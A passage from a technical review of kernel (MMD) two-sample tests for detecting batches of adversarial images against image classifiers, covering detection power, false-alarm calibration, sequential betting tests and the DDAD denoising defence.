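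DUAL detected 75% of batches of ten adversarial images, but only 7% when 40 clean images were added to each batch, which lowered the adversarial share to 20%. SAMMD's detection rate fell from 29.2% to 5.2%, about the rate at which it would flag clean batches.

Theory predicts that power falls steeply as the adversarial share falls, because the squared MMD is proportional to the square of the share. A batch of 50 with a share of 60% should therefore be about as hard to detect as a pure (fully adversarial) batch of 0.36 × 50 = 18, if the reference set also shrinks to 18. If the reference set stays at 50, its larger size gives the test more power, so the equivalent pure batch is only 11. For each share, interpolating in the table for pure batches at the two equivalent sizes gives a predicted range of power.

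| Adversarial share | Equivalent pure batch | SAMMD, predicted | SAMMD, measured | DUAL, predicted | DUAL, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24–32 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 11–18 | 0.31–0.45 | 0.34 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 4–8 | below 0.29 | 0.20 | below 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 1–2 | below 0.29 | 0.05 | below 0.75 | 0.07 |

The measurements fall inside the predicted ranges for both tests. The last two rows are a weak check, since there are no measurements for pure batches smaller than ten.

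The same law holds roughly for VD. Mixing in clean inputs reduced detection less there because the signal was so strong that a batch of ten adversarial inputs was already more than enough for detection.

USAD did worse than VD alone at the two lowest shares, where PCD had lost nearly all its signal and mostly added noise. A defender who expected heavily diluted attacks of this kind would do better to use VD alone. But VD alone would work poorly on the WideResNet-28, where it detected only about a third of fully adversarial PGD batches.

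### The same setting gives different results

The first row of the mixing table and the last column of the batch-size table use the same setting, with 50 adversarial images, PGD at 4/255 and the same ResNet-18. A later experiment on attacks made for other networks also includes this setting. All three results should agree to within sampling error.

| Test | Batch-size experiment | Mixing experiment | Transfer experiment |
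|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.832 | 0.828 | 0.562 |
| MMDAgg | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| MMD-FUSE | 1.000 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| DUAL | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

MMD-FUSE does better than MMDAgg in two of the experiments and worse in the third. The stated uncertainties are about 0.01, so chance does not explain these differences.

One possible explanation is that the mixing table swaps the labels of the two tests, which would fit the numbers better. Based on its results on pure batches, MMDAgg should have a power of about 0.36 to 0.45 at an adversarial share of 60%, but the table gives it 0.992 and gives MMD-FUSE 0.330. The swap is only a conjecture, so the ranking of the two tests remains unsettled.

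SAMMD's drop to 0.562 has no such simple explanation. It shows that results from two experiments with the same description can differ by 0.27, far more than would be expected from the printed uncertainties. Small differences between tests in these tables are therefore weak evidence that one test is better. USAD's lead over SAMMD appears in all three experiments and is too large to be explained by this variation.

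### Larger batches with few adversarial inputs

An attacker may hide a few adversarial inputs among hundreds of ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues tested adversarial shares of 10% or less at the larger perturbation budget of 8/255. They used batches of up to 1,000 images and kept the reference set at 100.

| Adversarial share | Test | 50 images | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
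| 10% | USAD | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 10% | DUAL | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.378 | 0.511 | 0.578 |
| 5% | USAD | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 5% | DUAL | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.056 |
| 2% | USAD | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | USAD | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |

The power of SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE stayed at or below 0.08 at all of these shares, even with 100 adversarial images in a batch of 1,000. For SAMMD, this follows from the squared-share rule. At a share of 10%, the signal is a hundredth of what it would be if every image in the batch were adversarial, so comparing 1,000 images with 100 reference images is about as informative as comparing two adversarial images with two reference images.

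Zhou and colleagues round the number of adversarial images in a batch down to a whole number, so a batch of 50 contains two at a 5% share and none at a 1% share. Some rows are also noisier than they would be with the stated 500 tests per entry. Every entry for DUAL and SAMMD is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests about 90 tests per entry. The extra noise would explain why DUAL's power at a 5% share seems to fall as the batch grows.

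USAD's power levels off mainly because the reference set is small. With *n* = 100 reference images, increasing the batch from *m* = 50 to *m* = 1,000 lowers the noise term 1/*n* + 1/*m* from 0.030 to 0.011, and an unlimited batch would lower it only to 0.010. With 1,000 images in both the reference set and the batch, it would fall to 0.002. If the squared-share rule holds for USAD, its power at a 5% share would then exceed the 0.961 it reached at 10%. Zhou and colleagues did not test a larger reference set, although clean images are easy to obtain.

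Shares of 1% or 2% would remain difficult. By the same calculation, a 2% share with 1,000 images on each side is harder than a 10% share with a batch of 50, where USAD had a power of 0.650. Checking images one at a time would not easily solve this. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms in 1,000 queries, while a 1% share means only ten adversarial images.

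### Budgets down to 1/255

A smaller budget also weakens the signal. The next table gives the power of SAMMD and then USAD, again for batches of 50 adversarial images. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18, and the others are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
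|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.160 / 0.298 | 0.554 / 1.000 | 0.986 / 1.000 | 0.107 / 0.748 | 0.310 / 0.998 | 0.953 / 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.148 / 0.219 | 0.250 / 0.985 | 0.792 / 1.000 | 0.102 / 0.196 | 0.158 / 0.634 | 0.467 / 0.989 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.147 / 0.528 | 0.139 / 0.850 | 0.478 / 1.000 | 0.055 / 0.640 | 0.094 / 0.980 | 0.491 / 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.190 / 0.810 | 0.226 / 0.842 | 0.682 / 0.987 | 0.051 / 0.135 | 0.075 / 0.312 | 0.402 / 0.966 |
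| PGD | 0.192 / 0.663 | 0.200 / 0.925 | 0.832 / 1.000 | 0.090 / 0.217 | 0.169 / 0.813 | 0.450 / 0.994 |

The difference between the two tests nearly disappears at 8/255, where USAD detected every batch on both datasets and SAMMD detected at least 94.8%. Most of the evidence for USAD's advantage on pure batches of 50 therefore comes from budgets of 6/255 and below.

At 1/255, USAD's power depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, the crudest attack, was the easiest to detect, while AutoAttack, a much stronger method, was among the hardest. Zhou and colleagues measured an underlying change in spread three times as large for FGSM (0.140) as for AutoAttack (0.046). The FGSM images also lay closest to the classifier's decision boundary.

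Selection may account for part of this. Zhou and colleagues say they detect adversarial examples that fool the classifier. A weak attack at 1/255 succeeds only on images that were already close to a decision boundary, and such images may have unusual features even before they are altered. If the batches contain only successful attacks, the test could be responding partly to the choice of images rather than to the perturbation. Running the test on the unaltered originals would settle the question. A real stream would also include failed attacks, which would dilute the successful ones in each batch.

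Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images and drew every batch in the 1,000 repetitions from them. The repetitions therefore show how much power varies between batches from this pool, but not how it would vary with another pool.

The classifier can affect detection more than the dataset does. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, USAD detected every batch at a perturbation budget of 1/255 for all five attacks, while SAMMD detected between 47% and 76%. A defender therefore cannot assume that a batch size chosen for one classifier will work for another, even with the same images and budget.

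Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks made for other networks, with a budget of 4/255 and features from a ResNet-18. USAD again detected every batch of 50. SAMMD's power against AutoAttack fell from 0.995 to between 0.37 and 0.40 when the images were made for one of the three other networks. Gao and colleagues had earlier reported a better result for SAMMD in a test that exchanged two closely related ResNets and used a larger budget.

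### Other ways to limit the perturbation

All the budgets so far apply to each pixel value separately. Zhou and colleagues also limited the L2 size of the whole perturbation, using values from 0.19 to 0.41. With 50 images from CIFAR-10, USAD and PCD achieved almost perfect detection at budgets of about 0.25 and above. Against AutoAttack and FGSM, USAD reached this level at about 0.19. SAMMD was clearly weaker at the same budgets.

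These are small perturbations. A per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows an L2 size of up to 0.87 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 allows up to 0.22. The smallest L2 budget in the experiment is a little larger than 0.169, the average change in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on CIFAR-10. A test using a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels failed to detect that attack with 10,000 images. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ, but it suggests how much a better choice of features and statistic can reduce the number of images needed.

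Sparse attacks change a few pixels by a large amount. When the attack could alter between 10 and 100 pixels, VD and USAD detected essentially every batch. Another series limited the sum of all absolute changes to 10, 20 or 30. At the lowest limit, VD had a power of 0.977, but PCD had only 0.231. PCD reached 0.719 at the highest limit. These experiments did not include an MMD test.

In a small test on video, Zhou and colleagues compared 40 frames from the clean and the attacked version of a clip, and detected 81.5% of the attacks. Frames from one clip are far from independent, so the result is weak evidence of how many unrelated images a defender would need.

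### What batch size a defender needs

The table lists the smallest batch that reached a power of 0.9 in the main experiments with PGD against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These published figures are a rough guide. A dash means that no test was run, and "over" means that the largest batch tested did not reach 0.9.

| Budget | Adversarial share | SAMMD | DUAL | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 50 | – | 50 |
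| 8/255 | 10% | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 500 |
| 8/255 | 5% | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| 4/255 | 100% | over 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 4/255 | 40% | over 50 | over 50 | 50 |
| 4/255 | 20% | over 50 | over 50 | over 50 |
| 2/255 | 100% | over 50 | – | 50 |
| 1/255 | 100% | over 50 | – | over 50 |

Some of these entries are upper limits. For fully adversarial batches at 8/255, only a batch size of 50 was tested, and USAD would presumably need no more than ten images, since ten were enough at 4/255. The entry for USAD at 2/255 is less certain because the test's power was 0.925 in the main experiment but only about 0.78 in the ablations.

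The squared-share rule is a reasonable guide for shares between those in the table, as long as the reference set grows with the batch. No rule for the budget is as dependable. In theory, halving a small budget quadruples the required number of inputs, but SAMMD's power against PGD was almost the same at 1/255 and 2/255 and rose steeply at larger budgets.

A defender can also test one window after another. When attacks at 4/255 make up 20% of the inputs, USAD flags 35% of 50-input windows. If the windows are independent, it flags at least one of five with a probability of about 0.88. The chance of at least one false alarm also rises, from 0.05 for one clean window to about 0.23 for five.

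Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Feng Liu of the University of Melbourne co-wrote the papers on SAMMD, DUAL and USAD, and there appears to be no independent replication of their power figures on adversarial images. The closest outside evidence is the benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, which tested three shares of FGSM images in batches of 10 to 10,000 images, but ran the kernel tests only on batches of up to 1,000. It predates all three tests and uses only five random splits per condition. Rabanser and colleagues also state that they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

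Pullu and colleagues reproduced that benchmark's detection rates with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05, which supports the older results but not the newer ones. In their own experiments on an online retailer's table of 137.5 million rows, an MMD test could not reliably detect an artificial change that flipped the values in only 0.29% to 0.57% of the rows.

A defender therefore cannot determine from the published figures what batch size to use on a new system. The figures cover two main image collections and a handful of classifiers, and USAD's results range from 0.14 to 1.00 even at a fixed budget of 1/255. To choose a batch size, a defender can attack the classifier to be protected, mix the resulting images with clean ones at the shares of interest, and count how often the test raises an alarm at each batch size.

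## Checks of the false-alarm rate

A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level if the reference and test inputs are exchangeable when there is no attack, meaning that reordering the pooled inputs doesn't change their joint distribution. Experiments can easily meet this condition, but real traffic often violates it.

### What makes a permutation test exact

To control the false-alarm rate, a permutation test requires the pooled inputs to be exchangeable when the batch is clean, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The actual arrangement is then no more likely than any shuffled one to give a high statistic.

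Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but draws can be exchangeable without being independent. If a researcher draws both sets at random from a pool of images full of near-duplicates, every split of the drawn images into the two sets is equally likely, so the test is exact.

Exchangeability also holds after any processing that treats all inputs alike, such as running each image through the same fixed network. It can fail if a quantity in the statistic depends on which inputs belong to the batch. USAD, for example, uses a covariance matrix to combine its two statistics. Zhou and colleagues prove that its false-alarm rate does not exceed the test's level if the matrix comes from clean images that are independent of the tested ones.

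The number of shuffles also slightly affects the false-alarm rate. With the 100 shuffles that Zhou and colleagues use, the true rate is 5/101, or 0.0495. Gao and colleagues leave the actual arrangement out of their p-value. In a permutation test with 100 shuffles, this omission would raise the rate to 6/101, or 0.059.

### Rates on clean images

To measure false alarms, Zhou and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves and drew the reference images from one half and the batches from the other. In their mixing experiment, the seven tests flagged between 3% and 6% of clean batches of 50. The rate was 3.8% for USAD, 4.0% for SAMMD and DUAL, 5.0% for MMDAgg, 5.6% for PCD and 6.0% for VD. If a test's true rate is 5%, most results from 1,000 batches will be between 3.6% and 6.4%. Only MMD-FUSE fell outside that range, with a lower rate of 3.0%. PCD also stayed close to 5% with batches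 of ten, where its rates were between 5.0% and 6.1%.

Two random halves of one dataset are exchangeable by construction, so these results mainly confirm that the software works. They do not measure how often the tests would flag clean traffic in a deployed system.

Gao and colleagues report rates for two other image collections:

| Test | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.053 | 0.049 |
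| MMD-D (trained deep kernel) | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| C2ST-L | 0.036 | 0.051 |
| C2ST-S | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| MMD-O (fitted Gaussian kernel) | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| ME | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| SCF | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| MMD-G (fixed Gaussian kernel) | 0.015 | 0.047 |

The low false-alarm rates for the Gaussian kernels on SVHN help explain their strangely low power there. Both tests flagged about 2% of adversarial batches at 8/255, about the same as for clean batches. It is unclear why the false-alarm rates were so far below 0.05.

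Two further tests had false-alarm rates far above the significance level. One applied MMD to local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point, based on the distances to its nearest neighbours. The other used features based on the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data in each direction. Gao and colleagues dropped both tests and attributed the false alarms to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation.

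The calculation must have treated the two sets differently. The neighbours for LID could have come from only one of the sets, or the reference images could also have helped to estimate the Mahalanobis distance. Sensitivity alone can't be the cause, because the features of two clean sets are exchangeable when both sets go through the same fixed calculation.

### The case for a wild bootstrap

Gao and colleagues argue that permutation tests are invalid for adversarial detection because adversarial inputs depend on each other. In their first example, an attacker alters images that the classifier was trained on, so each altered image depends on the whole training set through the classifier. In their second, the attacker makes several versions of one image.

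They measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel statistic that is zero for independent variables given unlimited data. They repeatedly drew two separate sets of 500 images and computed the HSIC between them. The HSIC averaged 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ for clean images. For adversarial images, the average rose with the perturbation budget, reaching 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ for FGSM on training images and 2.50 × 10⁻⁵ for four Square versions of each test image.

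The increase in the score from 2.19 to 2.50 is weak evidence of dependence. The estimator compares each image with itself, so it is positive even for independent data. For such data it averages (1 − *a*)²/*n*, where *a* is the typical similarity between two images. A fall in *a* from 0.895 to 0.888 would produce the whole increase, and perturbations cause such a fall by moving images slightly further apart. The pattern across budgets supports this explanation. Four versions of one image are most alike when the budget is small, so dependence should be strongest there, but at 6/255 the score was 2.21, almost the same as for clean images.

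Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, which replaces the shuffles:

1. Give each input a random weight. The weights form a sequence, *W*ₜ = e^(−1/*l*) *W*ₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/*l*)) εₜ, where the εₜ are independent standard normal numbers. A larger *l* makes neighbouring weights more alike.
2. Subtract the average weight within the reference set and within the batch.
3. Multiply every similarity in the MMD estimate by the weights of its two inputs and add up the results.
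4. Repeat with new weights, and compare the actual statistic with the values obtained.

The weights simulate the random error of the two sample averages. If neighbouring inputs are similar, neighbouring weights should be similar too, so that the simulated error is as large as the real one. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas a permutation test is exact at any sample size.

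Gao and colleagues tried eight values of *l* between 0.1 and 20 and chose 0.2, which brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 0.05. At that value the correlation between neighbouring weights is e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so the procedure barely adjusts for dependence.

### Whether dependent attacks cause false alarms

A false alarm is an alarm on a clean batch. If the null hypothesis is that the batch consists of independent clean inputs, dependence among adversarial inputs cannot affect the false-alarm rate, because a clean batch contains no adversarial inputs. An attacker who submits dependent inputs may trigger the alarm more easily, but that alarm would be correct.

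Gao and colleagues observed a raised false-alarm rate when they compared one set of adversarial images with another. A permutation test with a fitted Gaussian kernel rejected more than 5% of these comparisons, and the wild bootstrap corrected this. The ordinary test had a normal false-alarm rate on natural images. The raised rate is hard to attribute to dependence, because if both sets were random subsets of one pool, as in the HSIC calculation, they were exchangeable and the permutation test should have been exact.

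Zhou and colleagues, who share an author with the earlier study, went back to using permutations for USAD. Their null hypothesis is that all queries are clean inputs drawn independently from the reference distribution.

Dependence among clean inputs can cause false alarms. For example, a clean batch might contain 50 video frames, with ten nearly identical frames from each of five scenes. About 18% of the pairs in the batch then come from the same scene and have a similarity near 1. If the other pairs have a similarity of 0.61, the same-scene pairs raise the unbiased squared MMD by about 0.07 on average, well above the threshold of 0.04 in the running example. A burst of similar uploads from one user would have the same effect. VD may be especially vulnerable because it measures how much the inputs in a batch resemble each other.

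A defender can shuffle whole scenes instead of frames if the reference set consists of comparable scenes. With five scenes on each side there are 252 ways to assign them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. But the scenes then give the test only about as much information as five independent images on each side. The defender could also use a wild bootstrap with a larger *l*, keeping the frames in order and choosing *l* on realistic traffic. Tuning *l* on unrelated photographs, as Gao and colleagues did, favours values that don't account for dependence between frames.

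### Comparing images with their own altered copies

Matched sets cause the opposite error and may have distorted Carlini and Wagner's replication. When the batch consists of attacked versions of the reference images, shuffling breaks up the pairs. The shuffled sets then differ in content, so the threshold includes noise that the actual statistic lacks.

The effect can hide an attack completely. On CIFAR-10, with a bandwidth of 18 and images typically one bandwidth apart, the biased estimate averages about 0.016 across shuffles. Its unshuffled value for matched sets at 8/255 is at most 0.009, even if every perturbation pushes the average feature vector in the same direction, so the test would almost never reject.

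If the second sample consists of unaltered copies of the first, the biased estimate is exactly zero. No shuffle can give a lower value, so the p-value is 1. A researcher who checked the false-alarm rate this way would find no false alarms and might take that as a sign that the test is safe.

The video experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which compared clean and attacked versions of the same videos, may have a mild form of the problem. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.0% for pairs of clean clips. If they ran one clean comparison for each of their 65 videos, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would give no false alarms only about 4% of the time. The test would detect a difference between clips from different videos, so the two clean clips in each pair probably came from the same video. If so, the detection rate of 81.5% may understate the test's power.

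Random sampling from a large collection mostly avoids matched pairs. With 100 reference images and 50 adversarial ones drawn from the same 10,000 originals, the expected number of pairs is 0.5. Researchers who deliberately use matched images can randomly swap each original with its adversarial copy instead of shuffling the whole pool. This tests whether an attack leaves any trace, but defenders can't use it because they never see the originals.

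### Harmless changes in the data

Harmless changes in the incoming images, such as those from a new season or a new group of users, can also trigger an alarm. Such an alarm is statistically correct because the distributions differ, but a defender looking for attacks would count it as false.

Zhou and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles CIFAR-10. They used 30 reference sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images and tested 100 batches of 50 images against each. PCD flagged 7.8% of the clean CIFAR-10.1 batches and VD flagged 9.8%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Both methods flagged every batch of PGD images at a perturbation size of 4/255.

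They then raised the thresholds until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded them. PCD still detected 99.6% of the attacked batches and VD 99.9%. This shows that a strong attack is easy to tell apart from a mild natural shift, but the comparison favours the detector in several ways:

- Every image in the attacked batches was adversarial. VD had a power of only 0.26 against AutoAttack at 1/255 with the ordinary threshold, and a stricter threshold would lower it further.
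- The defender needs samples of the harmless shift to set the threshold. A threshold suited to CIFAR-10.1 may not suit the next change.
- The results are for PCD and VD separately, and do not include USAD's combined statistic.

A more powerful test also raises more alarms over natural shifts in the data. Larger batches help detect diluted attacks, but they also make small natural shifts statistically significant, because a consistent test detects any fixed difference once the sample is large enough.

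### Allowing for a small difference

A closeness test changes the null hypothesis from "the distributions are equal" to "the distance between them is at most ε", where ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* develops such a test for kernels. Permutation can't set the threshold, because samples from two distributions that differ within the tolerance are not exchangeable. The test instead uses a normal approximation to the distribution of the estimated distance when the true distance is exactly ε, the hardest case that the null hypothesis allows. The false-alarm rate is therefore approximate, and the method assumes independent data.

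The distance is a rescaled form of the squared MMD. For a Gaussian kernel it is

$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P,Q)=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)}{4-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2}.$$

The rescaled distance has a smaller denominator when both distributions are tightly clustered. In the paper's simulations with a fixed MMD, such distributions were easier to tell apart, so the rescaled distance matched the p-values better than the MMD did. The defender can set ε to the distance between two known datasets, such as last year's clean images and this year's.

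In the running example, tolerating a small shift reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. For simplicity, the example uses the plain squared MMD, with 500 inputs on each side and a normal approximation. Suppose a harmless shift has a squared MMD of 0.002 and an attack has one of 0.01. The ordinary test flags about 26% of the harmless batches and 88% of the attacked ones. A test that tolerates a squared MMD of up to 0.002 flags 5% of the harmless batches and about 71% of the attacked ones.

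The tolerance also lets attackers usually avoid detection by mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones. The squared MMD of a mixed batch is proportional to the square of the adversarial share, so this attack stays within the tolerance if it makes up less than 45% of the inputs. The test would then flag the batch at most about 5% of the time, however large the batch is. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending VD and PCD to closeness tests but have not yet developed a formal procedure.

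### The cost of testing all day

If a system receives a million clean inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50, it runs 20,000 tests a day. At a level of 0.05, these tests should produce about 1,000 false alarms. If another 20 batches a day are attacks and the test detects all of them, only about 2% of the alarms are real.

Lowering the test's level reduces false alarms but also reduces power. The next table shows the loss of power for an attack with a squared MMD of 0.1, ten times the value in the running example, again using a normal approximation with 50 inputs in each sample.

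| Level | False alarms per day | Minimum number of shuffles | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 99 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 999 | 0.69 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 19,999 | 0.54 |

The USAD experiments used 100 shuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/101. With that setting, a defender could not get below about 200 false alarms a day without giving up detection altogether. Gao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues report all their power figures at a level of 0.05, so these figures overstate the power a defender could expect at a stricter level.

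The extra shuffles need not take much time. With 999 shuffles at a level of 0.001, the test flags a batch only if no shuffled value reaches the actual one, so it can stop at the first that does. After *r* shuffles of a clean batch, the chance that the actual value is still the largest is 1/(*r* + 1). Adding up these chances gives an average of about 7.5 shuffles per clean batch, and only suspicious batches need all 999.

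The expected numbers of false alarms are averages over both reference sets and batches. If the defender uses the same 50 reference images all day and they happen to be unusual, the chance of a false alarm can be much higher for every batch. A larger reference set reduces this risk.

### Sequential tests

A defender could keep adding inputs to one batch and retest it each time, instead of testing separate batches. An ordinary permutation test doesn't allow this, because its false-alarm guarantee holds only for one sample size chosen in advance. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the example of researchers who find nothing in a clinical trial with 100 participants and try again with 200. Even with entirely new data each time, 50 tests at a level of 0.05 would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

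Sequential tests solve this problem by treating the evidence as winnings in a betting game. Shekhar and Ramdas developed a kernel version in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Use the earlier data to estimate the witness function *f*, which is high where reference inputs are more common and low where incoming inputs are. Scale it so that no bet can lose more than its stake.
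3. Choose a share λ of the current wealth to bet.
4. Take one new reference input *x* and one new incoming input *y*, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)).
5. Raise the alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a level of 0.05. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the distributions are equal, *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) have the same average regardless of the earlier data, so the bet is fair. Wealth in a fair game does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The defender can therefore check after every input and stop at any time. *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) attributes this guarantee to the bet being fair regardless of the earlier data. A test that restarts each morning would raise a false alarm on at most one day in 20 on average, compared with 1,000 false alarms a day for the separate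 batches.

In the running example, with a squared MMD of 0.01, a test that started with the best *f* and λ would need roughly 160 pairs of inputs to reach a wealth of 20 and about 360 to reach 1,000, the threshold for a level of 0.001. A level fifty times stricter therefore requires little more than twice as many pairs. A real test needs more pairs because it has to learn *f* and λ as it goes.

Xu and colleagues improve the choice of λ. A common method sets λ to the share that would have worked best on past bets, but early bets used a poor estimate of *f*. Their method instead calculates how the current estimate would have performed on each past pair if that pair had been left out of the estimation. They also make the bets more cautious while data are scarce. Together, these changes gave higher power than earlier betting strategies on various real and synthetic problems.

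The game has practical drawbacks for adversarial detection. Each incoming input needs a new clean reference input, so a million queries a day would use up a million clean images. Wealth also tends to shrink during long clean periods if the bets are substantial, and if an attack starts late, the wealth has to recover from that loss before it triggers an alarm.

Dependence among clean inputs also breaks this guarantee. If the last 20 frames show the same street, the next frame will predictably show it too, and the test's bets succeed without any attack. For sequential tests, *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) suggests using only one of every few inputs, far enough apart to be nearly uncorrelated. A defender who did this would wait longer for an alarm and leave the skipped inputs unchecked.

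## Evaluations as part of a defence and against informed attackers

An alarm is useful only if the defender can act on it, so researchers have studied MMD tests as part of a complete defence. An attacker who learns of the test may also try to evade it, and researchers have studied this mostly by attacking their own tests.

### DDAD: test the batch, then clean it

Throwing away a flagged batch also throws away the clean inputs in it. DDAD, the defence of Zhang and colleagues, keeps every input. It adds two parts to an ordinary image classifier: an MMD test with a kernel fitted in advance, and a denoiser, which is a network that tries to remove the perturbation. Training leaves the classifier unchanged and works as follows:

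1. Attack the training images and fit a kernel of the same form as SAMMD's to separate the clean images from the attacked ones.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the attacked images and pass them through the denoiser.
3. Adjust the denoiser to reduce both the squared MMD between its outputs and clean images, and the classifier's loss on those outputs.

In use, DDAD compares each batch with clean images held back from training. If the squared MMD is below a fixed threshold, the whole batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise, the batch goes through the denoiser first.

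The next table compares DDAD with the strongest competitors that Zhang and colleagues list. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that receive the right label. Purification methods clean every input with a generative model without first testing for attacks. The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Images and budget | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
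|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best purification | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DDAD | 78.61% | 53.85% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best purification | 70.74% | 42.15% |

DDAD's lead in robust accuracy is not always this large. With a bigger network on CIFAR-10, DDAD reached 67.68% and the best competitor 66.56%. Against a different attack, a purification method reached 88.40%, slightly above DDAD's 87.13%.

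### Why these accuracies do not measure power

DDAD's lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from its denoiser. When Zhang and colleagues removed the test and denoised every batch, robust accuracy rose from 67.53% to 71.76%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 85.07%. The test therefore lowers accuracy on attacked images by about 4 points and raises it on clean images by about 9, because it keeps clean batches from being denoised. If every batch is either fully clean or fully adversarial, the test improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 68% of batches are adversarial.

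This also shows why robust accuracy is a poor guide to the test's power. A test that flagged every batch would have the highest robust accuracy, 71.76%, but a false-alarm rate of 100%.

One also cannot infer power from robust accuracy. Suppose the denoiser gets 71.76% of the images in flagged batches right. An overall accuracy of 67.53% then implies a power of 0.94 if the classifier gets every image in the unflagged batches wrong, but only 0.37 if it gets 65% of them right.

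### Batches of 100, and mixed batches

Zhang and colleagues tried batch sizes from 10 to 110 and found that performance was stable above 100, so they used 100 throughout. They judged stability by clean accuracy, which reflects false alarms but not misses. With a fixed threshold, smaller clean batches exceed it more often because their MMD estimates are noisier. A permutation threshold would rise to account for that noise.

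Mixed batches are harder for DDAD because it has to treat all 100 images in a batch the same way. The third column below shows the weighted average of its clean and robust accuracies, which is the accuracy it would reach if it could treat each image as it would in a pure batch.

| Adversarial share | DDAD | DDAD if it could separate images | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 86.7% |
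| 20% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 81.8% | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 63.4% |

The loss is largest at 30%, where the test seems to flag nearly every batch and so sends the 70 clean images through the denoiser too.

The result at 10% looks better than it is. Denoising every batch would have given about 84%, so most batches must have passed the test, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude. The clean images can contribute at most 84.7 points to the total of 91.2. The undefended classifier must therefore have labelled about two thirds of the attacked images correctly, so the attack hardly worked on it. If every attacked image had fooled the classifier, accuracy would have been 84.7%, below the best competitor's.

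### A fixed threshold in place of a level

DDAD flags a batch when the squared MMD exceeds 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 0.02 on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds based on results on validation data. They also state that they set the maximum false-alarm rate to 5%, but choosing thresholds this way does not guarantee that rate, and the thresholds would need adjusting for any other batch size.

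On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was the same at every threshold from 0.05 to 1.00. On ImageNet, raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.030 cut robust accuracy from 53.75% to 0.46%, because attacked batches then reached the classifier without any cleaning. At thresholds of 0.015 and below, clean accuracy was two points lower. Of the values tried, only 0.020 and 0.025 worked well for both clean and attacked images, and a defender would have to find that range again for every new classifier, dataset and perturbation budget.

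### From batches to single inputs

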